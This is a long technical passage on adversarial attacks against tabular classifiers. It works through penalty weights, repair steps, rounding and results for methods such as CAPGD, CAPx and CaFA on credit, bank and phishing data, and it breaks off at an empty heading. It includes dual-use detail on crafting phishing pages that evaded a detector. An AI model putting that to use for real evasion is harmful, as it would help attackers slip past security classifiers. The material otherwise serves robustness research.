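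Raising the weights may also achieve less in the 2021 attack than the theory suggests, because Simonetto and colleagues use only the sign of each component of the combined gradient. In the earlier example with three connection times, the loss gradient for the shortest time is 0.6 and the penalty gradient is 1. Any weight above 0.6 reverses the direction in which the attack moves this feature, but weights of 1 and 100 move it by the same amount.

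A direct test would be to run constrained PGD on the same rows, with the same steps, at penalty weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. If using a single weight is the problem, the attack should succeed on different rows at different weights, and the four runs together should solve many more rows than the best run alone.

### Choosing the final row by its sum

The weights affect not only where the attack moves but also which row CAPGD returns, since it keeps the one with the highest sum. Suppose it visits these two rows:

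| Row | Probability of the correct label | Loss | Penalty | Sum | Useful to the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 22% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | no, it breaks a constraint |

CAPGD returns row B, and by the time the evaluation checks the constraints, the attack has discarded row A.

A weight above 2 would reverse the choice between these two rows. But if row B's penalty were only 0.003, the weight would have to exceed 200. No fixed weight excludes every such row, because a violation can be arbitrarily small and still make the row invalid.

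The extra loss in row B also doesn't help the attacker. At a threshold of 50%, a row needs a loss of just over 0.69 to fool the model, and any more only makes the model more confident in its error. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the sum can keep rising as the row becomes less valid and the model becomes more confident than the attack requires. In an attack on images, where every point within the budget is valid, choosing the point with the highest loss does no harm.

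CAPGD could make bad choices more often because its printed algorithm omits the repair step after the first update, although Simonetto and colleagues write that repair follows every update. The first changed row would then be compared with the others without being repaired, even though the first step is the longest. The published code may differ from the printed algorithm.

The attack already computes every penalty at every update, so a simple remedy is to check each row then and keep the highest-loss row that satisfies the constraints. Recording these checks would also show how many of CAPGD's failures come from the choice of the final row rather than from the search.

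### How the augmented Lagrangian method adjusts the weights

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, an attack can adjust them as it runs. The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, does this by combining a linear term, whose weight changes, with a squared penalty. For a single constraint g(x) ≤ b, it works as follows:

1. Start from the original row with a multiplier λ = 0 and a penalty parameter ρ above zero.
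2. Hold λ and ρ fixed and take gradient steps to maximise loss − λ(g(x) − b) − (ρ/2)(g(x) − b)². Where g(x) − b is below −λ/ρ, the constraint has ample room and its terms have no gradient.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + ρ(g(x) − b)). The multiplier rises if the row breaks the constraint and falls if there is room to spare.
4. If the violation has hardly shrunk, increase ρ.
5. Return to step 2 and continue from the current row.

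Each constraint has its own multiplier, so a rule measured in dollars and one measured in percentages can end up with very different weights.

In the example with a loss of 2x and the constraint x ≤ 1, let ρ be 1. In the first round, λ is 0 and only the squared penalty acts. The maximum is at x = 3, and λ rises from 0 to 2. In the second round, the linear term exactly cancels the slope of the loss, so the maximum is at x = 1. Both the solution and the multiplier are now correct, and ρ is still 1. A squared penalty alone would need an infinite weight to reach the same point.

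The squared term also solves the problem with the cosine. In their second post, Degrave and Korshunova show that gradient descent can fail on a problem of this kind even when λ is set to its correct value. Updating λ by plain gradient steps doesn't converge either. λ keeps growing while the constraint is broken and is still large after the constraint holds again, so the solution oscillates around the limit. Platt and Barr proposed a correction in 1988, called damping, that stops the oscillation.

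Ramirez and colleagues found the correct solution for every limit ε they tried between 0.1 and 0.8 using their damped updates, which they explain are equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method. At 30°, the function with the correct multiplier curves downwards, so the solution is a local peak instead of the valley the method needs. The squared term adds upward curvature, and for ε = 0.5 any ρ above about 1.54 turns the peak into a valley.

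Rony and colleagues brought the method to adversarial attacks on images in 2020. Their attack, ALMA, looks for the smallest change that makes the model err, so misclassification is the constraint and distance is the objective. The standard method was too slow because it must finish a search before each update of the multiplier, so ALMA updates the multiplier at every step. This made the multiplier jump to very high values, so ALMA smooths it with a moving average. For one image of a handwritten digit, smoothing reduced the size of the final change from 2.13 to 1.71. Every ten steps, ALMA also raises ρ by 20% if it has found no adversarial example and made little progress towards one.

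ALMA returns the smallest change it found that fooled the model, so a pass-or-fail test, not a sum, determines the result. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, its median change was 0.38 with 1,000 passes through the model. An older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a good fixed weight for each image, had a median change of 0.40 with almost 8,000 passes. Both fooled the models on every image. Fixed weights can therefore work well if the attack tunes them for each input, but the tuning takes many passes through the model.

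### CAPx on the credit data

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* applies the augmented Lagrangian method to tabular data. Its attack on individual rows, CAPx, minimises the size of the change and treats misclassification as one more constraint, with its own multiplier. Once the row has crossed the model's threshold by a tiny margin, more confidence does not improve the objective, so there is no benefit in breaking a feature constraint to increase it.

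All the penalty parameters start at 1, and CAPx multiplies them by a fixed factor at regular intervals, up to a cap. The printed algorithm for CAPx takes the larger of the cap and the new value, which would raise every parameter to the cap or beyond at the first increase. This is probably a misprint, because the companion algorithm, which finds one change for many rows, takes the smaller value. CAPx keeps the change that passes the success test.

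The paper compares CAPx with MoEvA2 and plain PGD on the credit data, with a perturbation budget of 0.4 and two levels of compute. It includes plain PGD only in the shorter run.

| Setting | CAPx | MoEvA2 | Plain PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 iterations, MoEvA2 population of 64 | 45.2% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 625 iterations, MoEvA2 population of 640 | 56.6% | 69.4% | not reported |

CAPx did much better than MoEvA2 in the short run but worse in the long one, where MoEvA2 took 2,030 milliseconds per iteration, compared with 326 for CAPx. Gradient attacks with adjustable weights can thus find many successful changes quickly, but evolutionary search does better when it has enough time.

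These results don't show how much the adjustable weights contributed, because the comparison includes neither constrained PGD nor CAPGD. CAPx also differs from constrained PGD in its objective, its optimiser and its choice of the final row, and any of these could account for part of its success. Isolating the effect of the weights would require running CAPx as published and again with every multiplier and penalty parameter frozen.

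The credit model is also a weak target. It classifies 80.67% of the test loans correctly, but 80.27% of them belong to the larger class, so a model that approved every application would do almost as well. Success rates on this model are weak evidence of how CAPx would do against the networks from 2021 or 2024.

CAPx may also face easier constraints. The paper defines a feature constraint as a differentiable inequality, g(x) ≤ b, and doesn't describe treating equalities separately. One could write the instalment formula as two inequalities, with the instalment neither above nor below the computed value, but the paper doesn't mention this. It learns linear equalities from data on water-treatment plants and turns each into an upper limit, so a row can fall any distance below the correct value and still pass.

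The paper also does not describe any rounding. A loan term of 47.3 months falls within the limits of 36 and 60, although lenders offer only those two terms, and there is no simple way to exclude it with a differentiable inequality. Some of the changes that CAPx counts as successes might therefore fail the full set of rules from 2021.

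## Why a penalty leaves equalities and ratios slightly broken

With a large enough penalty weight, the attack's best stopping point is one where the equality holds exactly, but an attack that moves in finite steps can keep overshooting it. Some relations don't need a penalty. A loan's monthly instalment follows from its amount, interest rate and term, so an attack can change those three features and calculate the fourth. Constrained PGD arguably breaks such relations because it treats a calculated value as a free feature and relies on a penalty to keep it close to correct.

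In credit scoring, applicants can change only some of the model's features, and the lender's internal processing produces the others, as Simonetto and colleagues point out in *TabularBench*. For example, an applicant can ask for a smaller loan, but the lender calculates the instalment.

### Why an ordinary step breaks an equality

A row with three features, a, b and c, is a point in space. The rows with a ≤ b + c fill the space on one side of a plane, so a row well inside that region stays valid after a small step. The rows with a = b + c form the plane, and a step from one of them stays on the plane only if the change in a exactly equals the sum of the changes in b and c.

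Signed steps can't keep a − b − c unchanged if all three features move. Each feature goes up or down by the step size α, so a − b − c changes by ±α or ±3α.

A step that keeps the gradient's proportions can stay on the plane if the attack first removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the plane. For a loss gradient of (0.5, 0.3, −0.4), this leaves (0.3, 0.5, −0.2), where the change in a equals the sum of the other two changes. Constrained PGD does not remove this part. When a row satisfies the equality exactly, the penalty's gradient is zero, so the first step follows only the loss gradient and usually leaves the plane.

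### Overshooting with a fixed step

Suppose the original row is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the loss gradient is (0.5, 0.3, −0.4) everywhere, and the attack takes signed steps of 0.01 without a repair step.

| Update | a | b | c | Residual (a − b − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

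The first update follows the signs of the loss gradient. From then on, the penalty's gradient has a size of 1 for each feature and outweighs the loss. The second update therefore lowers a and raises b and c. Each change reduces the residual by 0.01, so together they reduce it by 0.03, three times as much as necessary. The third update reverses all three changes. The residual keeps alternating between 0.01 and −0.02, so the attack never returns to a valid row.

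Dividing the gradient by its length doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty alone determines the direction, a step of 0.01 changes the residual by 0.01 × √3, or about 0.017. A residual of 0.01 then alternates between 0.01 and −0.007.

The attack could avoid overshooting by using the size of the residual. If the residual is 0.01, each of the three features should move by a third of that, or about 0.0033. But constrained PGD uses only the penalty's gradient, which doesn't depend on the size of the residual.

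### Smaller steps and the checker's tolerance

With steps of 0.001, the residual alternates between 0.001 and −0.002. Steadily shrinking the steps can therefore bring the residual of a linear equality very close to zero, as long as the penalty outweighs the loss. With 1,000 updates and a budget of 0.2, the schedule that Simonetto and colleagues attribute to the original attack reaches steps of 2 × 10⁻⁸. The residual could then fall below 10⁻⁷, which is less than half a cent for a feature with a range of 40,000 dollars. But in 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the last steps might not change some features.

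In a run of ten updates, the same schedule shrinks the steps so quickly that the later ones cannot undo the first. With a budget of 0.5 and signed steps, a residual of 0.05 after the first update can fall no lower than 0.033.

Whether a small residual makes a row invalid depends on the tolerance, the largest residual that the checker accepts. In their 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues define a constraint as satisfied only if its penalty equals zero, so the tolerance is zero. Taken literally, this definition can reject correct rows. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so the row (a, b, c) = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) fails the test a = b + c.

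The released software, TabularBench, lets users set a tolerance for a single equality or pass the checker one tolerance for a whole list of constraints. An equality written with the operator == has no tolerance of its own. Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2024 paper on CAPGD gives the tolerance used in its experiments.

According to the documentation, every row in the supplied datasets satisfies all the constraints. If the credit data keep instalments in whole cents, rounding alone produces residuals of up to half a cent, so the tolerance for the instalment formula must be at least about 0.005 dollars, unless the group replaced the recorded instalments with calculated ones.

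The effect of a tolerance also depends on the units. TabularBench's example runs the checker on rows in original units, where a tolerance of 0.01 allows an instalment to be wrong by up to one cent. For the ratio of a loan to annual income, the same tolerance allows an error of one percentage point, or 600 dollars of the loan for someone who earns 60,000 dollars.

### How scaling changes the correction of a ratio

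Suppose this applicant asks for 12,000 dollars, so the ratio is 0.2. The constraint is ratio = loan ÷ income, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the two sides. The table shows the size of the penalty's gradient for each feature, before and after scaling the features to the range 0 to 1. The original feature ranges are made up for this example.

| Feature | Gradient in original units | Range of the feature | Gradient after scaling |
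|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loan | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 40,000 | 0.67 |
| Income | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 | 0.67 |

The gradient for the loan is 1 ÷ income, and the gradient for income is loan ÷ income². If the recorded ratio is too high, the attack can reduce the penalty by lowering the recorded ratio, raising the loan, or lowering the income.

In original units, an attack that follows this gradient changes almost nothing but the ratio. It raises the loan by less than a millionth of a dollar while lowering the ratio by 0.01. This is like recalculating the ratio, except that the attack can overshoot.

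After scaling, the three features share the correction almost equally, which can undo part of the attack. Suppose the attack raises the loan to 15,000 dollars because this increases the model's loss. The correct ratio is now 0.25, so the recorded 0.2 is too low. The penalty pushes the ratio up but also pushes the loan back down. Recalculating the ratio instead would correct it without reducing the loan.

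A single unusual row in the training data can make the correction increase the violation. If one applicant earned 10 million dollars, the range of incomes would be 50 times as wide, and the scaled gradient for income would be 33 instead of 0.67. A step of 0.01 along the penalty's gradient, rescaled to unit length, would then change income by about 100,000 dollars and the other features very little. For the applicant with the 15,000-dollar loan, income would rise from 60,000 to 160,000 dollars, so the correct ratio would fall from 0.25 to 0.094 and the violation would grow from 0.05 to 0.106.

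Multiplying both sides by income gives ratio × income = loan. The same rows satisfy this equation exactly, but as with the packet-size limit, rewriting the constraint changes the size of the penalty. The penalty is now 60,000 times as large, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of one cent in the loan instead of 600 dollars. Whether a row passes can therefore depend on how the user writes the constraint.

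Unlike a = b + c, a ratio defines a curved surface, so even a step along its slope leaves the surface. If income rises from the original row's 60,000 dollars to 66,000, following the slope lowers the ratio from 0.2 to 0.18, but the correct ratio is 12,000 ÷ 66,000, or about 0.182. Small denominators make the curve steeper, and at zero the ratio is undefined. TabularBench's safe division returns a fallback value there, but the calculated ratio can then jump when the denominator reaches zero.

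### The loan instalment formula

The instalment formula curves too, because it contains a power as well as products. For the earlier 10,000-dollar loan over 36 months, the instalment is 332.14 dollars. It rises by 3.3 cents for each extra dollar borrowed and by about 57 dollars for each extra percentage point of monthly interest, and it falls by about 7.70 dollars for each extra month.

The instalment is proportional to the loan, so the slope of 3.3 cents per dollar is accurate for a change of any size. The slope for the term is accurate only for small changes. Using it to estimate the instalment when the term goes from 36 to 60 months gives 148 dollars, but the formula gives 222.44 dollars. The credit data allow only these two terms, so every permitted change is large. Rounding an intermediate term to 36 or 60 months also changes the correct instalment again.

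It is harder to say how many of the ten credit relations are equalities. TabularBench's *Datasets* explains that a Python file for each dataset defines its relations, in a function called get_relation_constraints, but gives only totals for the credit data. The papers and documentation identify three credit rules:

- The instalment must match the loan, the interest rate and the term.
- The number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts.
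- The term must be 36 or 60 months.

Only the instalment rule gives a formula for one feature in terms of others. In the 2021 paper, Simonetto and colleagues also give the example of a rule that the total credit amount must equal the monthly payment times the number of months, but don't say whether it is one of the ten.

### How the repair step works

Wherever a constraint has the form f = ψ, CAPGD's repair step overwrites the feature f with the result of the formula ψ (Simonetto et al., 2024). If the attack has lowered the loan from 10,000 to 9,000 dollars, the repair sets the instalment to 298.93 dollars, whatever value the attack had given it. The equality then holds up to rounding error, regardless of curvature, step sizes and penalty weights.

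Overwriting a single feature can use more of the perturbation budget than necessary. In TabularBench's example, where the first feature must equal the sum of the other two, the repair turns (0, 1, 2) into (3, 1, 2), which moves the row a distance of 3. The nearest valid row, (1, 0, 1), is only 1.73 from the original.

The repair also changes how the other features affect the loss, and the attack's gradient doesn't account for this. In the example with a = b + c, the loss gradient for c is −0.4, so the attack lowers c. Lowering c by 0.01 alone would raise the loss by 0.004, but the repair then lowers a by 0.01 too, which reduces the loss by 0.005, so the change to c makes the attack slightly worse.

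An attack could avoid this by replacing a with b + c before it computes the gradient. The gradient for c would then be −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, and the attack would raise c instead. CAPGD's published update computes the gradient first and repairs the row afterwards.

### What happens without the repair step

To measure what the repair step contributes, Simonetto and colleagues ran CAPGD without repair at each update. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on the credit data, where lower values mean a stronger attack.

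| Model | Before the attack | CAPGD | CAPGD without repair at each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 38.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 5.3 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 17.9 |
| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 30.4 |

Robust accuracy rose by an average of 12 points, more than after the removal of any other component that the group tested.

On the phishing data, the repair step changed robust accuracy by at most 0.1 points for any model, probably because it had nothing to correct. The published descriptions of the phishing relations mention limits, such as the one on hostname length, and if-then rules, but no feature that is calculated from a formula. The result therefore doesn't show that penalties can enforce equalities.

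The credit results could be used to defend penalties, because the attack often succeeded without repair at each update. Its success rate on rows the model had classified correctly was 92% for RLN, 73% for VIME and 55% for TabNet. Averaged over the five models, it kept about three quarters of CAPGD's effect on accuracy. If penalties alone had enforced the equalities in these runs, calculating the values exactly would be helpful but not essential.

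However, the weakened version of CAPGD probably still included a final repair. TabularBench has separate switches for CAPGD's repair at each iteration and its repair at the end, and both are on by default. Simonetto and colleagues describe the weakened version as lacking repair at each iteration, which suggests that they turned off only the first switch.

The step sizes also suggest a final repair. Even if CAPGD halves its step at every checkpoint, the tenth update has a step size of 0.031 with a budget of 0.5. If instalments ranged over 1,500 dollars, a change of 0.031 in that feature would be 47 dollars. Steps this large would hardly ever bring the instalment within a cent of the correct value. Without a final repair, such high success rates would require a very loose tolerance, or changes that mostly avoided the features in the equalities.

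The ablation therefore probably compares repair throughout the search with a single repair at the end. The single repair works less well, plausibly because the model evaluates rows with wrong instalments during the search, and correcting the instalment at the end can undo the model's error.

In the 2021 credit results, 61.68% of constrained PGD's rows were valid. This doesn't show that penalties can enforce equalities either, because the attack may have relied on its repair function, not the penalty, to satisfy the instalment formula.

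MoEvA2 is better evidence that an attack can succeed without calculating exact relations. It uses the same penalties, and Simonetto and colleagues describe no repair step for equalities, yet in 2021 it found valid rows for every credit application. It starts with copies of the original row and combines values from existing candidates, so it can leave all the features in an equality unchanged, whereas a signed gradient step moves every mutable feature whose gradient isn't zero. Zeng and colleagues' experiment with frozen features also suggests that leaving related features unchanged is an effective way to keep rows valid.

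Leaving features alone may miss successful attacks that require changing the loan and the instalment together. This could be one reason CAPGD with full repair did much better than MoEvA2 against VIME on the credit data, though the two attacks differ in many other ways.

TabularBench's two switches make this easy to test directly. An experimenter could run CAPGD on the credit data with both repairs on, only one on, and both off, at the same tolerance. If penalties can't enforce equalities, the success rate should fall close to zero with both repairs off. Recording each equality's residual after every update would show whether the attack overshoots, as in the example with a = b + c, or stops before reaching a valid row.

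## How rounding breaks logical rules that the penalty had satisfied

Gradient attacks treat every feature as continuous, so they may stop at 3.4 slashes in a web address, or at 0.5 for a feature that must be "no" (0) or "yes" (1). The repair step makes equations hold, but it doesn't turn these values into whole numbers. Rounding them changes the row a second time. The penalties acted on the row before rounding, so a rule that held there can fail in the final row.

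### An if-then rule before and after rounding

The if-then rules for phishing have the form "if a is above 0, b must be above 0". For the rule about "http" (a) and slashes (b), the penalty is the smaller of those for "a ≤ 0" and "b > 0", with the tiny margin τ:

min(max(0, a), max(0, τ − b))

The penalty is zero at b = τ for any a, so a tiny fraction of a slash satisfies the rule until rounding returns it to 0.

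An attack can easily end up there. Suppose the number of slashes ranges from 0 to 20, τ is 0.001, and the model's loss rises slightly as that number falls. The attack takes signed steps of 0.05, 0.005, 0.0005 and so on, as in the 2024 schedule for constrained PGD.

| Stage | "http" (a) | Slashes (b) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the first update | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
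| After the second update | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After the tenth update | 1 | 0.089 | 0 |
| After rounding | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |

The first update follows the loss and lowers b from 1 to 0, removing the only slash. The second follows the penalty and raises b to 0.1, which is enough to bring the penalty to zero. After that, only the loss acts on b, and the remaining steps are too short to change the outcome. If the second step had been as long as the first, b would have returned to 1 and rounding would have left it there, so the outcome depends on the step size and the feature's range.

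The attack could also have satisfied the rule by removing "http", but the gradient does not point in that direction. The minimum passes on only the gradient of the smaller penalty, which at a = 1 and b = 0 is the one for slashes. Because τ is so small, the slash penalty is the smaller one whenever a is above 0.001, even if removing "http" would weaken the attack less.

The tiny penalty can also make a checker miss the violation. A row with no slash has a penalty of 0.001 whether it has one "http" or five. A checker that applies a tolerance of 0.01 to every rule, to allow for rounding in the instalments, would accept both rows.

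Writing the rule as "at least 1" instead of "above 0" avoids the problem, and the two are equivalent for whole numbers. The second penalty becomes max(0, 1 − b), which stays above zero until b reaches 1. The constraint grammar allows this form. It also makes the choice between the two options more balanced, since removing one "http" and adding one slash now each reduce their penalty by 1.

Rounding can also make a rule apply when it didn't before. In the bank data that Ben-Tov and colleagues used, a customer with no earlier contacts must have "unknown" as the outcome of the previous campaign. Suppose an attack lowers the number of contacts from 1 to 0.4 and leaves the outcome at "failure". The rule doesn't apply to 0.4 contacts, but rounding changes 0.4 to 0, and the "failure" outcome then breaks the rule.

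Rounding to the nearest whole number never reverses the order of two values, so a hostname that is at most as long as its address remains so. But rounding can make two different values equal, which breaks a strict comparison. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' phishing data, an address must contain fewer digits than characters, but 44.6 digits and 44.9 characters both round to 45. Sums can fail too, since 0.6 + 0.6 ≤ 1.2 becomes 1 + 1 ≤ 1.

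### The loan term and the one-hot categories

A list of permitted values leaves wider gaps than whole numbers do. The penalty for the loan term is its distance from 36 or 60 months, whichever is nearer. It rises from 0 at 36 months to 12 at 48 and falls back to 0 at 60, so an attack that starts at 36 has to pass through higher penalties to reach 60. Rounding 47.3 to 47 months doesn't help, because 47 isn't a permitted term either.

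Suppose an attack on the 10,000-dollar loan at 1% a month stops at a term of 48 months and sets the instalment to match. The formula gives 263.34 dollars, and its penalty is zero. Moving the term to a permitted value breaks the formula either way:

| Term | Correct instalment | Error if the instalment stays at 263.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 332.14 | 68.80 too low |
| 48 months | 263.34 | none |
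| 60 months | 222.44 | 40.90 too high |

Rounding a loan's term makes its instalment wrong, so the instalment has to be recalculated after the rounding, not before. Even then, the new instalment can return the model to the correct prediction, in which case the attack fails.

This is a calculation, not an experimental result. Simonetto and colleagues don't name the 19 immutable credit features, so it is unclear whether the attack could change the loan term. The rule restricting the term to 36 or 60 months suggests that the attack could, since an immutable term would never break that rule.

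Even if the term was mutable, the perturbation budget was too small to switch a loan between 36 and 60 months. If scaling turns 36 months into 0 and 60 months into 1, the 2021 budget of 0.2 allows a change of 4.8 months and the 2024 budget of 0.5 allows 12. A 36-month loan could therefore reach at most 48 months, and only if the term used the entire budget. A more realistic result is 38 months with a matching instalment of 317.61 dollars. Rounding returns the term to 36 months, which leaves the instalment 14.53 dollars too low.

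The same limit applies to categories. Switching from one category to another changes two one-hot columns by 1 each, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Any fully valid row within a budget of 0.2 or 0.5 must therefore keep its original categories and yes-or-no values. MoEvA2's successes on the credit data show that such rows can still fool the model.

An attack that moves these features wastes part of its budget. Suppose four features raise the loss equally, by 1 per unit of distance, and two of them are yes-or-no features. With a budget of 0.5, the attack moves each feature by 0.25 and raises the loss by 1.0. Rounding then returns the two yes-or-no features to their original values, which leaves a gain of 0.5. If the attack had frozen those two, it could have moved the other two by 0.354 each and gained 0.71.

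With a larger budget, rounding each one-hot column separately can produce rows with no category or several. Three columns at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 all become 0, while columns at 0.6 and 0.7 both become 1. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* counts both results as invalid. Its method sets the highest column to 1 and the others to 0, which always leaves exactly one category.

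### Rounding at the end or during the attack

The simplest approach is to run the whole attack on continuous values and round once at the end, but the attack then cannot adjust to the effects of rounding. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* measured the effect of this approach on 1,000 rows of network traffic, using attacks against CatBoost, a decision-tree model. The attacks queried the model instead of following gradients, so the results concern rounding and not penalties.

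| Attack | Predictions changed without rounding | Predictions changed with rounding at the end |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |

Boundary Attack probably lost more to rounding because it looks for rows just across the model's decision boundary, where a small change can restore the original prediction. When the attacks targeted a particular class, both reached it for every row without rounding, but with rounding HopSkipJump reached it for 48.3% of rows and Boundary Attack for 12.2%. A2PM, an attack designed for tables that uses whole numbers and permitted category combinations throughout, changed 89.2% of predictions. The model had only four features, and the test did not check relations between them.

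In their 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues round whole-number features back towards their original values, and they do so after every update. Compare this with ordinary rounding for a feature that starts at 3:

| Value after the update | Nearest whole number | Rounded towards 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 4.6 | 5 | 4 |

Each feature is rounded toward its original value so that rounding can't push it past its limits. This also keeps the row within the budget, because no feature ends up further from its original value than before.

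Rounding towards the original value also protects most of the if-then rules. If b was positive in the original row and is still positive after the update, it rounds to 1 or more. In the example with slashes, 0.1 would round up to 1 instead of down to 0. The rule can break only if a and b were both 0 in the original row and the attack raises a to at least 1 but b only to a value below 1.

However, small steps never add up. A count at 3 that moves to 3.4 returns to 3, and the next update starts from 3 again. Constrained PGD's first and longest step is 0.05, so no count with a range below 20 can change. CAPGD's first update can use the whole budget of 0.5, but if it spreads this equally over the 63 phishing features, each one moves by 0.063, which is a full unit only for counts with a range of at least 16. Small steps back toward the starting value become too large. If a count that started at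 3 has reached 4, a step back to 3.9 is rounded to 3.

The 2024 results show that rounding by itself is not the main obstacle on the phishing data, though it could have made constrained PGD's short steps even less effective. CAPGD used the same if-then penalties and succeeded on most of the phishing rows against TabTransformer, although the repair step that Simonetto and colleagues describe handles only equations. If the evaluation checked for whole numbers, the program must have rounded somewhere, and most of CAPGD's examples still succeeded after rounding. If the evaluation didn't check for them, fractional counts can't have caused any of the recorded failures.

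### Choosing valid values at every step

TabPGD, the first stage of CaFA, keeps feature types valid throughout. It starts from a random row near the original that has valid types. In each iteration, it moves every numerical feature by a fixed fraction of that feature's range, in the direction of the gradient's sign, and then rounds the integer features.

For a categorical feature, TabPGD adds up each category's gradient over the iterations and selects the category with the largest total, instead of moving the columns. Suppose the gradients for categories A, B and C are −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in the first iteration. TabPGD selects B. If the gradients at B are 0.2, −0.4 and 0.3, the totals become 0.1, −0.1 and 0.5, and TabPGD switches to C. The model never receives a row that is 60% one category and 40% another, so each gradient is computed at a category that exists.

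How TabPGD rounds values to whole numbers is less clear. Ben-Tov and colleagues write that it rounds to the nearest integer, but their pseudocode rounds up. Their step size is 1/3,000 of a feature's range, which is 0.1 for a feature with a range of 300. Rounding to the nearest integer would undo every such step, and rounding up would undo every downward one. In one of their examples, however, the number of digits in an address falls from 15 to 14. The program may round away from the current value, which would turn any step into a full unit, or the random start may have caused the change.

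After TabPGD has made the model misclassify a row, CaFA projects the row onto the relations. It keeps most features fixed and uses Z3, a logic solver, to find new values for the others. It frees the features that the rules restrict least first, and uses a binary search to free as few as possible, up to half of the features. The new values must satisfy the types, the relations and the distance limit together. They are not rounded afterward, so the rules remain satisfied. CaFA tries to change few features at this stage because the projection can still undo the misclassification.

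### CaFA's results with mined rules

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA with rules they mined with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. Each rule names one value for every feature, and a row must match at least one of those values. The algorithm starts with all possible rules and deletes every rule that a training row breaks. Continuous features would have too many values, so the program first groups their values into a few bins.

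The table gives the percentage of rows that satisfied these rules and fooled the model. PGD used tuned settings. The "Few features" attack ran TabPGD repeatedly and froze the least useful feature after each run.

| Data | Attack | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | PGD | 3.3 | 67.1 |
| Phishing | TabPGD | 54.7 | 82.5 |
| Phishing | TabPGD, few features | 77.7 | 87.6 |
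| Bank | PGD | 54.3 | 26.9 |
| Bank | TabPGD | 66.9 | 88.5 |
| Bank | TabPGD, few features | 68.2 | 87.8 |
| Adult | PGD | 24.5 | 51.2 |
| Adult | TabPGD | 79.0 | 82.7 |
| Adult | TabPGD, few features | 79.9 | 83.2 |

On the phishing data, a different dataset from the URL data in the other experiments, the full attack succeeded on 77.7% of rows before projection, and PGD succeeded on 3.3%. Replacing PGD with TabPGD accounted for 51 points of the 74-point difference, and limiting how many features change accounted for the other 23. On the other two datasets, limiting how many features change added only about one point before projection.

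The 51 points don't measure the effect of valid types alone. TabPGD also scales each step to the feature's range and uses a different budget, which limits the change in each numerical feature to a thirtieth of its range but sets no distance limit for categories. TabPGD can therefore switch a category without using any of its budget, while the L2 budgets for the credit data rule out such a switch. Ben-Tov and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to the handling of mixed features, giving step size as an example, and to the small number of features that the projection changes. To isolate the effect of types, one could run TabPGD with the same steps and budget but select valid values only at the end.

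The type of rule may also exaggerate the benefit. If the checker takes fractions as they are, a yes-or-no feature at 0.5 matches neither 0 nor 1 and can't help satisfy any rule, so each fraction PGD produces can violate many rules. The rules are otherwise lenient. On the bank data, they caught only 7.9% of deliberate violations, about a tenth as many as the denial constraints from the main experiments.

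Those stricter constraints allow a comparison between TabPGD, which here had no projection or information about relations, and constrained PGD, which had penalties for the relations. The table shows the percentage of rows that were valid and fooled the model.

| Data | Constrained PGD | TabPGD | TabPGD, few features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 3.4 | 19.3 | 47.4 |
| Bank | 10.9 | 9.9 | 16.0 |
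| Adult | 25.4 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

On the phishing data, keeping types valid and changes small helped the attack more than penalties did. But on the adult data, where all 13 features are categories or whole numbers, constrained PGD did better than both versions of TabPGD. If invalid types were the main reason constrained PGD failed, TabPGD should have had its clearest advantage on that dataset.

Limiting TabPGD to changing a few features stopped helping once the solver enforced the denial constraints. On the phishing data, the solver's projection raised TabPGD's success rate from 19.3% to 67.0%, but raised the few-feature version's rate only from 47.4% to 58.5%. PGD's rate rose from 0.3% to 2.3%, so the solver could do little for rows that started far from valid values.

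Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested validity without mined rules by trying to build the altered pages for 11 real phishing sites. Enforcing types made some of the changes possible, for instance by giving the address a whole number of characters. With the most successful version of the attack, they could build pages that evaded the model for about 55% of the sites. For one page, they had to make the address one character longer, remove one digit and add a mail function, which they placed in code that never runs. Adding the mined denial constraints worked no better than limiting the number of changed features, because the mining had missed some subtle relations, such as those between the shares of different kinds of links.

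*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* used CaFA in 2026 to compare a neural network with two kernel methods, which classify a row by its similarity to training rows. On the phishing data, with changes limited to 3% of each feature's range, the network's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 46.7% after TabPGD and to 38.1% after projection. The more robust kernel method's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 60.6% after TabPGD and to 56.4% after projection.

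Each of these three accuracies covers only the rows that satisfied the constraints at that stage, so they describe different sets of rows. On the bank data, with a budget of 1%, the network's accuracy even rose from 87.8% to 90.3% after TabPGD, probably because many of the rows it misclassified were invalid and so weren't counted. Robust accuracy, as Simonetto and colleagues define it, avoids this effect by counting invalid rows too.

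## Why every gradient attack fails on the botnet data

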